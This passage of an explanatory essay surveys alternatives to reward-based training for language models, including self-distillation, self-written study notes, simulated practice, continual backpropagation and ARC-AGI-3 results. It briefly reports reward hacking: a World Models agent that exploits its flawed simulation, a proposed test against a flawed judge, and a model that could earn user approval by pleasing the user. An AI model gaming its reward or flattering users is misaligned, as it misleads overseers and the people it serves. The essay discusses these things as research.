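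The bar over the second $\theta$ means that training changes only the student. The KL divergence is zero wherever the context doesn't change the model's prediction of the next token, so training concentrates on the tokens where it does.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give a simple example. A user asks for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and the model ends the range at n + 1, which in the programming language Python includes n. The user replies, "Don't include n." Suppose for simplicity that only two tokens could follow the n, with these probabilities:

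| Next token | Student | Teacher | Log of teacher ÷ student |
|---|---|---|---|
| "+ 1" | 90% | 20% | −1.504 |
| Closing bracket | 10% | 80% | +2.079 |

The divergence here is $0.9\times1.504-0.1\times2.079\approx1.15$. If training could adjust the scores of the two tokens directly, one gradient step of size 1 would lower the probability of "+ 1" from 90% to about 83%. The rest of the function would hardly change, because the teacher and the student give its tokens similar probabilities. GRPO would have made every token of the failed function less likely.

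#### The reward inside the method

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, proved that this procedure is itself a form of RL. Suppose that a learner increases a reward $r$ but pays a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from its present policy $\pi$. The best policy for that goal is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi(y\mid x)\,e^{r(y,x)/\beta}.$$

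Anyone who knows $\pi^*$ can work backwards to the reward. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the model with the extra context behaves like $\pi^*$. Up to scaling and a constant, the reward is then

$$r(y,x,c)=\log\pi(y\mid x,c)-\log\pi(y\mid x),$$

which is the last column of the table, added up over the attempt. Nobody has to write a reward function, because the model's own response to the context supplies one for every token. But the reward is only as good as the model's understanding of that context.

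#### New skills and new facts

Shenfeld and colleagues used worked examples as the context. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters succeeded 42% of the time without an example and 100% with one. They read 50 of its solutions and found sound reasoning in all of them, so the model wasn't just copying the examples. They then trained one model on tool use, science questions and medical questions in turn. Self-distillation improved each skill and kept the earlier ones, while ordinary imitation of the examples lost much of each skill as soon as training on the next began.

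They also taught the model about natural disasters that had happened after its pretraining. After self-distillation, the model answered 89% of questions fully correctly, close to the 91% it reached when given the right article. It reached 80% after imitating written answers, and only 9% after next-token prediction on the articles. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries had needed aid in 2025, it reached 98% after self-distillation and 80% after imitation.

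The method took about four times as long as imitation and depended on a capable model. It did worse than imitation at 3 billion parameters, 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. It also failed to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length. Shenfeld and colleagues present the method as a complement to RL for cases with examples but no reward, and they compared it only with other ways of using examples.

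#### Learning from error messages

Hübotter and colleagues compared self-distillation with RL on 131 competitive programming problems. Their method, SDPO, gives the teacher the error messages from a failed attempt and, if another attempt at the problem passed, that solution too. With Qwen3 8B, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, while the RL method, GRPO, reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. A version of SDPO that gave every token in an attempt the same credit also beat GRPO, so SDPO's advantage seemed to come from the richer feedback as well as the more precise credit.

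SDPO still relies on a reward, because the programming tests determine which attempts can serve as solutions. But it can learn before any attempt succeeds, which GRPO can't. Hübotter and colleagues picked nine problems that the model almost never solved in 64 attempts and trained on each separately. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53% of runs, compared with 42% for simply trying again and 36% for keeping the feedback in the context. This supports Patel's view that some lessons need to go into the weights, although the context could hold only the most recent feedback.

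#### A less favourable re-test

The main comparison had a flaw. Hübotter and colleagues trained on all 131 problems with half of the tests for each, then measured accuracy on the same problems with all of the tests. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. Accuracy on the new problems changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

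| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO improved Qwen3 8B by 18 points on the problems it had practised, even on tests it hadn't seen, but the model had learned to solve those particular problems and little else. This criticism doesn't apply to the result for the nine hard problems, where the only aim was to solve the problem at hand.

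The pattern was similar on science questions. SDPO and GRPO did about equally well on the subject they had trained on, but SDPO made the model worse on other subjects. Training on chemistry with SDPO lowered the model's accuracy in physics from 59% to 47%, whereas it was 60% after training with GRPO.

Adhinarta and colleagues also looked at the direction of each update. If $J$ is the expected reward on new problems and $g$ is an update, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the reward by

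$$J(\theta+\eta g)-J(\theta)\approx\eta\,\nabla J(\theta)\cdot g,$$

so the step helps only if $g$ points at least partly along the gradient of $J$. SDPO's updates were far less noisy than GRPO's, as its inventors had hoped. But on Qwen3 8B they pointed slightly away from the gradient, and on the other two models they followed it less closely than GRPO's did. Unlike GRPO's noise, a consistent error in the teacher's advice doesn't average out.

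A second experiment casts doubt on whether these models learn from reviewing solutions. In the method of *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the teacher sees a correct solution to a mathematics problem, and the student learns to imitate the teacher. Adhinarta and colleagues replaced the solution with one to a different problem, or removed it. With its long reasoning switched off, Qwen3 8B scored 19% on three competitions before training. After training, it scored 33% when the teacher had seen the correct solution, 33% when the teacher had seen a solution to a different problem, and 45% when the teacher had seen none. The gain came from imitating the teacher's long reasoning, which was switched on. When the teacher's long reasoning was off too, the student stayed at about 20%.

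Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, likewise found that self-distillation improved reasoning only under narrow conditions and otherwise failed to help or made models worse. One cause may be that the teacher is given the answer and doesn't need to express doubt, while the student has to work without the answer and needs to write "wait" and check. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that training a model to stop expressing uncertainty can badly damage its reasoning, even if every solution it learns from is correct.

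#### After the first mistake

The teacher gives feedback only on text that the student wrote, which causes trouble when the student makes an early mistake. Suppose the student writes that 7 × 8 is 54 in the third line of a long calculation. The teacher may give "wait" a high probability as the next token. But the student continued the calculation instead, so the teacher may give "wait" a high probability again at the following position. The student is repeatedly trained to write "wait" but is never trained on the correction that should follow.

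Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this *prefix failure* in *Trajectory-Refined Distillation*. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured its effect by having teachers finish students' wrong attempts from various points. The more of the attempt the teacher had to continue from, the less often it reached the right answer. The paper's method therefore trains on all of a successful attempt but only the beginning of a failed one. In *Pass the Baton* (2026), the teacher briefly takes over the writing when the student needs to change course.

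Jiang and colleagues have the teacher rewrite the whole attempt, then train the student on the corrected version. In their tests, this raised Qwen3 8B's average accuracy on five sets of competition problems from 41.4% to 50.1%, compared with 47.2% for ordinary self-distillation and 49.0% for the RL method GRPO. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) similarly has the model revise its answer after reading a critique, then trains it to give the revised answer on the first try, using a reward to give better revisions more weight.

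Jiang and colleagues list Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2 and GLM-5 as recent models whose developers trained a student model on a teacher's predictions for the student's own attempts. So this kind of training already works in large commercial models, but usually with a separate teacher and alongside RL. Public experiments in which a model teaches itself from feedback have only used models with up to about 14 billion parameters. Hübotter and colleagues found larger gains in larger models and left tests on leading models to future work. The re-test makes it unclear whether those gains would carry over to new problems.

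### Study material that a model writes for itself

A student who wants to remember a chapter might summarise it, make up questions and work out what follows from it. A model can write similar notes and then train on them. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT used RL to teach a model to write notes that help it learn. Their method, SEAL, has two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage, writes a list of its implications and trains on the list. In the outer loop, it answers questions about the passage without seeing the text. The researchers kept the notes that led to the best answers and trained the model to write similar ones.

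A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training on the passage. Training on the passage raised this only to 33.5%, and adding the model's own notes raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of the outer loop, training with the model's notes raised the score to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% achieved with notes from the much larger GPT-4.1.

The model in SEAL learns facts through next-token prediction on the notes, and the reward only trains it how to study. RL may play a similar part in human thinking, but SEAL's version takes a lot of compute, because evaluating each set of notes requires training and testing a copy of the model. This took 30 to 45 seconds even for a model of this size. SEAL also gradually forgot earlier passages as it trained on new ones.

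#### Whether a model's own writing is varied enough

In *AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy told Patel that one reason to doubt this approach is that a model's reflections vary too little. If you ask a model to reflect on a chapter ten times, each answer looks reasonable, but all ten are nearly the same. Similarly, he said ChatGPT tells only about three jokes. A model that trains on too much of its own writing therefore gets worse, and its answers become even less varied. Researchers call this *model collapse*.

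Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed an extreme case in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Rare material disappeared first, because each model slightly underrepresents what appears rarely in its training data. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each generation's training data, the models degraded much less.

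Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) what happens if new text joins the old instead of replacing it. For a simple statistical model, they could calculate the answer. If each generation learns only from the last, the errors add up, and after $n$ generations the error is $n$ times the original. If all the data stay in the pool, it is

$$1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots+\tfrac1{n^2}<\tfrac{\pi^2}{6}\approx1.64$$

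times the original, however long the process continues. Their experiments with language models also found no collapse when the data accumulated. Karpathy's warning is therefore right about a model that feeds only on itself, and much less worrying for one that keeps its books.

Studying a document in several different ways also helps a model learn it. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta had a model propose ways to study a document, such as making a timeline or inventing a rhyme, and then carry them out. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way correctly answered 66% of difficult questions based on Wikipedia, about four times as many as with ordinary training on the articles. The method resembles Karpathy's description of reading as working through a set of prompts, and it uses no reward.

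At larger scale, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that it had used model-written rewrites of some of the pretraining text for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. In a test, training an early version on the original text ten times gave 23.8% accuracy on factual questions, while training it once on each of ten rewrites gave 28.9%. Model-written text is therefore already useful in training very large models. SEAL goes further by having a model decide during use what to study and learn from the results how to study better, but this has not yet been shown at that scale.

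### Practice in a simulation that the model builds

None of these methods gives a model more experience of taking actions, which it would need to learn politics or run a business. Patel's most speculative proposal, which he calls *dreaming*, is for a model to write a simulation of the job it has been doing and practise there. At the end of a session, a user would type a command to make the model spend a huge amount of computation rehearsing for that user's work. Programs such as EfficientZero already learn Atari games partly by playing imagined ones.

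In dreaming, the learner's experience comes from a simulation, which also supplies the score, but the learning is still RL. The reward is therefore still fragile, and the learner can exploit mistakes in the simulation as well as in the score.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber ran into this in *World Models* (2018). Their program learned to simulate a video game in which monsters throw fireballs, then practised in the simulation. In one version, it survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the simulation but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than moving at random. It had found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing. When the researchers made the simulation more random, this stopped working, and average survival fell to 918 steps in the simulation but rose to 1,092 in the real game.

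Simulations have improved a great deal since then. Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that their agent Dreamer 4 had learned to find diamonds in the game Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It learned from recordings of human players and then practised entirely in a learned simulation. It still needed those recordings and a reward for each milestone, and it found diamonds in fewer than 1% of attempts.

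Language models can also invent their own exercises when a computer can check them. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one model both write small programming puzzles and solve them, while a program ran the code to check the answers. The solver earned a reward for being right. The puzzle writer earned

$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if nobody solves the puzzle}\\ 1-\bar p & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

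where $\bar p$ is the solver's average success rate, so hard but solvable puzzles paid best. Without any human-written problems, a 7-billion-parameter model slightly outdid similar models that had trained on tens of thousands of them. The result depends on a perfect simulator, since running a program shows exactly what it does. No public experiment has shown a leading model building a simulation of an office or an election and getting better at the real thing by practising in it.

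Sutton and Javed think simulation is the wrong direction and call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their *big world hypothesis*, as Sequoia Capital summarises it, is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations for as long as it acts. Yet Sutton's own agent would also plan with a learned model of the world, which is a kind of simulation. It would correct that model after every action, whereas a model that trains overnight on its own simulations gets no correction until morning.

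### Learning that never stops

Sutton and Javed's alternative is to keep reward but drop the separate training phase, so that an agent learns from every moment of its life, as animals do. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the phrase "continual learning" would once have made no sense, because nobody thought of any other kind of learning.

Ordinary neural networks are bad at this because they forget old skills and gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the second problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained a network to tell two kinds of picture apart, then repeated this with one new pair after another. It got 89% right on an early pair but only 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Some of its units, the elements that make up a network, had stopped responding to anything,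 and others had become near copies of each other.

Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, replaces a few of the least useful units as training goes on. For each unit, the algorithm keeps a running score

$$u\leftarrow\eta\,u+(1-\eta)\,|h|\sum_k|w_k|,$$

where $h$ is the unit's output, the $w_k$ are the strengths of its connections to the next layer, and $\eta$ is just below 1. A unit that is usually silent, or that nothing listens to, gets a low score. The algorithm gives such a unit new random incoming connections and sets its outgoing ones to zero, so that the change doesn't disturb what the network is doing. The new unit then has a period of protection to become useful. In a layer of 1,000 units with a replacement rate of 1 in 10,000 per step, this happens about once every ten steps.

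With this change, the network kept learning new pairs well for thousands of tasks. The change also helped a simulated four-legged robot learn to walk by RL while the ground's friction kept changing. The standard algorithm gradually lost the ability to adapt.

Continual backpropagation works with any learning signal, so it doesn't compete with reward. It keeps a network able to learn new things, while AI companies are most concerned about networks forgetting old ones. The picture experiment tested whether the network could learn the next pair, not whether it remembered earlier ones. Sutton says forgetting is also "totally curable" with the ideas behind the algorithm, but these experiments don't show that. The networks were also tiny by today's standards. Sutton and Javed are aiming for a trillion-parameter mind that never stops learning, but nobody has publicly shown the method working in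 a leading language model.

Some commercial systems do learn from use, in a more limited way. Patel's example is Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers and learns from which ones they accept, across more than 400 million requests a day. Each acceptance is a reward, and the rewards from all users are used to train the same skill. Patel points out that no company has used this method to teach a model something different for each user, because one person's session contains enough for a human to learn from but far too little to train a model.

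## What an alternative to reward-based training would have to show

Karpathy makes claims about both machines and people, so an alternative to RL must meet a different standard for each. A method that could train a model on a single user's session would be a great advance even if it worked nothing like a brain, and a theory could describe human learning perfectly but be no use to an AI company.

A better method for training machines must outperform outcome-based RL with the same resources. A better model of human learning must predict how fast people learn, which mistakes they make, and which unpractised tasks they can do afterwards. Skill alone doesn't make a program a good model of people. A chess program that never blunders, for example, is a poor model of a beginner because it doesn't make a beginner's mistakes.

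### Six tests of a machine method

The cost has to include the computing spent on failed attempts, a teacher model's predictions and simulated practice, as well as people's work in writing tasks and checks. With that total fixed, researchers could compare a new method with RL as follows:

| Ability | Experiment | Result that would favour the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from few real attempts | Allow ten attempts at an unfamiliar task | More success on the eleventh |
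| Learning without a score | Give only ordinary comments and consequences | Better marks in an exam the learner never sees graded |
| Transfer | Train on some subjects and test on others | A larger gain on the unpractised subjects |
| Keeping old skills | Teach 20 skills in turn, then retest them all | Less forgetting, with the last skill learned as well as the first |
| Resisting reward hacking | Train against a flawed judge and track a reliable one | The reliable score keeps rising after RL's has peaked |
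| Improving with more computing | Repeat the comparison with 10, 100 and 1,000 times the budget | A lead that doesn't shrink |

A new method could be useful without winning on all six tests, but a win on one can hide a loss on another. A simple measure of transfer is the gain on unpractised tasks divided by the gain on practised ones. In the re-test by Adhinarta and colleagues, self-distillation raised a Qwen model's score by 18 points on practised problems and lowered it by 2.5 points on new ones, a ratio of about −0.14.

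An alternative to reward-based training would have to work without using a score at any stage. Most methods that researchers have tried so far use one somewhere, if only to decide which lessons to keep. Researchers also need to avoid looking at the test results until they have finished adjusting the method, because otherwise they will use those scores to choose its settings.

The last test matters because a method that does better than another with little computing can fall behind as computing increases. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, points out that RL has no well-fitted public trend like the one for pretraining. He cites Toby Ord's rough estimate, based on a few published charts, that RL would need about a million times more computing for a gain comparable to a new GPT generation. If that is roughly right, a method that improved only modestly with each tenfold increase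 in computing could eventually overtake RL.

### Counting experience

Researchers also disagree about what counts as experience. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, gave their program EfficientZero 100,000 moves in each of 26 Atari games, which is about two hours of play. The human players it competed with had also had two hours to get used to each game. The usual score compares both with random play:

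$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{program}-\text{random}}{\text{person}-\text{random}}.$$

EfficientZero's average was 194% and its median 109%. DQN, an older program, had needed about 925 hours of play to do roughly as well. The average overstates how well EfficientZero usually played, because its 1,432% score in Breakout makes up more than a quarter of the total. It beat people in 14 games but barely learned some of the others. In Frostbite it scored 296 points, compared with 4,335 for a person.

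In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel doubts that this makes EfficientZero more sample-efficient than people, since it plays dozens of simulated games for each real step. These are really short continuations rather than whole games. Before every move, the program extends a tree of possible continuations 50 times, adding one imagined position each time. It also searches again from old positions during training. The published settings imply at least 30 million of these extra searches, so its experience depends enormously on what one counts:

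| What counts | EfficientZero | Human player |
|---|---|---|
| Real play | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Positions imagined while choosing moves | 5 million, equal to 100 hours of play | Unknown |
| Positions imagined while restudying old moves | At least 1.5 billion, equal to over 3 years of play | Unknown |
| Experience before the first game | None | A lifetime |

Imagined positions are better counted as computing than as experience, because they contain no facts about the game beyond those in the 100,000 real moves. For a task like running an election campaign, where real attempts are scarce, the relevant figure is the two hours of real play. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues that frames used for world modelling or planning must count too. That is right when a program plans by trying moves in a copy of the real game, since the copy supplies new facts.

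Training can take a lot of computing. According to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), training on two hours of play with one graphics card takes 4 to 4.5 hours for the program DreamerV3 and 145 to 150 hours for the program DIAMOND. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) also finds that methods that need few frames tend to be slow. They often need fewer frames because they train on the same experience repeatedly. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports that more replay consistently gives better results, though to save computing, its experiments used less replay than the best known amount.

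EfficientZero's success also supports Sutton's view more than it supports outcome-based RL. The program learns partly by predicting what will follow each move and comparing the prediction with what it observes. When Ye and colleagues removed that comparison, the average score fell from 194% to 88% and the median from 109% to 34%. They explain that each observation supplies at least a few hundred numbers, compared with one for a reward.

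#### Evolution and pretraining

The bottom row of the table is the hardest to settle. Patel puts the sample efficiency of language models in training at a millionth of a person's. A rough estimate for text gives a smaller gap. Someone who heard or read 50,000 words a day for 20 years would take in about 365 million words, and Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 40,000 times that number. According to Patel, optimists reply that companies pay for this training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions, so what matters is how quickly the finished model learns within a session.

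Karpathy regards pretraining as a crude replacement for evolution. If he is right, a fair comparison of human and machine learning should count both or neither. But leaving both out favours the model on any subject that people have written about. Pretraining text contains algebra and French, for example, often with worked exercises, while the few gigabytes of DNA that evolution passes on contain neither.

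Researchers can still compare two machine methods by starting both from the same pretrained model and counting only the training that comes afterwards. To compare machines with people, they need tasks on which earlier experience helps as little as possible.

### Unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is an attempt to provide such tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of 135 turn-based games, 25 of them public, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player can press a few keys or click on a square, and has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. The designers avoided words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier.

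Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve every one. For each level, the human baseline $h$ is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which leaves out those who gave up. A model that takes $a$ actions scores

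$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

If people need 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets 1%. Reasoning between actions is free.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* shows how quickly that changed:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
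| 2 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Some smaller models from the same autumn still scored below 6%. Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra, the strongest GPT-6 model, reached at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software preserved its hidden reasoning between turns. Chollet accepts that kind of software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out tools made for the benchmark but allows general settings available to all of a company's customers.

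With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to keep using fewer actions. The result seriously challenges the view that models trained with RL can't learn something new from a little experience. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pretraining, RL and alignment together, so we can't tell from the score how much RL contributed. The model also doesn't learn by RL while it plays, since it works out the rules from its context. RL may have helped to produce a good learner that then learns in some other way.

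Earlier practice could also explain part of the score. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a company could generate huge numbers of similar games and train on them, and suggests that something like this happened with the two previous versions of the benchmark. Google's Gemini 3 used the colour code of those puzzles in its reasoning, though the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Astra's best run was also more expensive than human play, at about $340 per game, whereas the foundation paid people about $13 per attempt plus a small bonus.

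Differences in learning may not explain all of the early gap either. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five public games with short strings of text instead of grids, and people no longer needed fewer steps than models. The foundation had argued that models could see the grids well enough, because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game once researchers gave it suitable software. On another game, the same software left it at 0%. Both results could be right, since models may struggle to see the grids more in some games than in others.

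#### Playing well and playing like a person

RL-trained models already score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so a high score there would hardly prove the value of an alternative, but the benchmark remains useful for testing models of people. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) had 64 people think aloud as they played the public games. The researchers compared 144 successful games by people with 119 by language models that had extra software for memory and planning.

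| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which the player described a rule only roughly | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Average actions between a rule first taking effect and the player recognising it | 90.8 | 24.4 |
| Wrong conclusions about the rules | 15 | 593 |
| Slips, such as clicking in the wrong place | 136 | 7 |

People and models drew on familiar games about equally often, but people explored more often without a particular idea in mind. Some of the differences are partly due to the method, because Liu and colleagues told people to explain themselves in detail rather than play quickly, and models write down their beliefs as definite claims, which makes errors easier to find. A program that played exactly like these models would still be a bad account of human learning. To meet the second standard, it would have to be slow to notice the rules, describe them only roughly and sometimes click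 in the wrong place.

### Learning that lasts

A model loses what it works out in one of these games once its context is gone. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, complained in February 2026 that companies train their systems and then release them "kind of frozen", according to Mathrubhumi's *Hassabis cited opportunities for AI to advance science, medicine, drug discovery* (2026).

Tests of continual learning teach skills one after another and then retest the early ones. If $a_{i,j}$ is the score on skill $j$ just after training on skill $i$, the average forgetting over $T$ skills is

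$$F=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{j,j}-a_{T,j}\right).$$

A low $F$ isn't enough, because a learner that never gets above 30% may forget nothing, while one that reaches 80% on every skill and later drops to 75% forgets 5 points. *ARROW* (2026), which tests agents on sequences of Atari games, found that its agents struggled with certain games even when trained on one game at a time, so a poor result in a sequence could reflect a hard game as well as forgetting.

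The self-distillation experiments measured how well a model kept three skills, while the continual backpropagation experiments measured how well a network learned each new task in a sequence of thousands. A convincing test would need to make both measurements on a capable model over long sequences of tasks.

The demonstration should also involve tasks more like those of a real job. In *Thoughts on AI progress*, Patel recalls a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought the reply missed the point, since human workers are valuable precisely because nobody has to build a training process for each small part of their work.

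The anecdote suggests an experiment in which a biologist corrects a model's judgements for a week, as she would a new assistant's. Researchers would then test the model on new slides from her laboratory, on slides from another laboratory, and on its old skills. For comparison, they would train a model with RL, using the same corrections as rewards. A new method would pass if its model judged the slides as well as the assistant and better than the RL-trained model, without losing old skills. The method could store what it learns in weights, in notes or in a very long context, as long as the evaluation takes the storage it needs into account. Some optimists expect contexts long enough to hold six months of work, and if they are right, changing the weights may be unnecessary.

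### Relativity from the books of 1911

Hassabis has proposed the much harder test of training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (quoted in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*). Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis now expects human-level AI within two to three years.

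The test has an unusually clear pass mark. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun should bend starlight by about half the correct value, which is 1.75 arcseconds. His finished theory, general relativity, gives the full value and also explains a small drift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers already knew about that drift, so a system could adjust a bad theory to fit it, which makes the starlight the better check.

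Huxiu's commentary *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) argues that no current AI could pass an easier version of the test, which uses special relativity and a cut-off of 1901. It says a model trained on old physics would look for answers within it and wouldn't question absolute time. But the article also says that Einstein had no more material than his contemporaries. If so, he reached special relativity from the knowledge available at the time, so the argument shows that the step is hard but doesn't show that a machine can't take it.

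Giving a model the knowledge of 1911 and nothing later is difficult. Telling a modern model to ignore what came afterwards doesn't reliably work, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), so researchers have to train one from scratch on old text. The largest such model in mid-2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. *Introducing talkie* says it learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. It can't take Hassabis's test because its training text already discusses general relativity. Its makers avoided using modern AI tools to read the scanned pages, because these tools can insert present-day facts into old documents.

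*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks by asking models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model can't recall events after its cut-off, its training data may contain no later text, or the model may just be bad at recalling events. Weak models are also a problem for the test as a whole, because a model might fail because it was trained on too little text. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives an estimate of a little over a trillion tokens of usable historical text, less than a tenth of what Llama 3 was trained on.

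Passing this test would be remarkable, but it might not favour an alternative to RL. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a small model that starts from text published before 1900, was taught physics and then trained with a basic policy gradient, which is an RL method. Researchers would also have to avoid helping the model. If it wrote a million theories and a modern physicist picked the right one, the choice would supply about 20 bits of information. One famous discovery is also a very small sample, so a better test would include many discoveries from different periods.

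### Results that would refute the sceptics

Sceptics about RL should also say which results would change their minds. The clearest would be strong transfer from short, scored tasks to long work that nobody scored during training. Researchers could give one copy of a pretrained model outcome-based RL on a wide range of checkable tasks, and give another copy further pretraining with the same amount of compute. Both copies would then spend months on work unlike anything in their training, such as running a small shop or planning a local campaign, and judges would assess the results without knowing which copy produced them. If the RL copy did much better, and its lead grew as the training tasks became more varied, it would be hard to maintain that rewards for final outcomes can't teach general intellectual skill.

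Studying commercial models can't settle this, because their training mixes too many ingredients. Patel quotes Millidge's observation that companies have spent billions of dollars on experts who write questions and example answers for them. In December 2025, Patel argued that this spending is itself evidence that companies expect their models to go on learning poorly at work, since a learner like a human wouldn't need to rehearse every program it might use. He partly accepts another explanation for the spending, that it is cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately.

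By June 2026 Patel saw RL as a way of making models competent enough to start learning from real work. In his scenario for the end of 2027, a model works beside someone for a week and then gets a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, self-distillation or simulated practice moves what it learned into its weights. That is still a reward of at most one bit a week, and a model could learn to earn it by pleasing its user. Researchers could test how much the reward matters by replacing the user's verdicts with coin tosses. If the model improved just as much, it would be learning from the content of the week's work.

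No result of this kind would refute Karpathy's claim about people. The puzzle experiment with lottery bonuses would be a better test of that.
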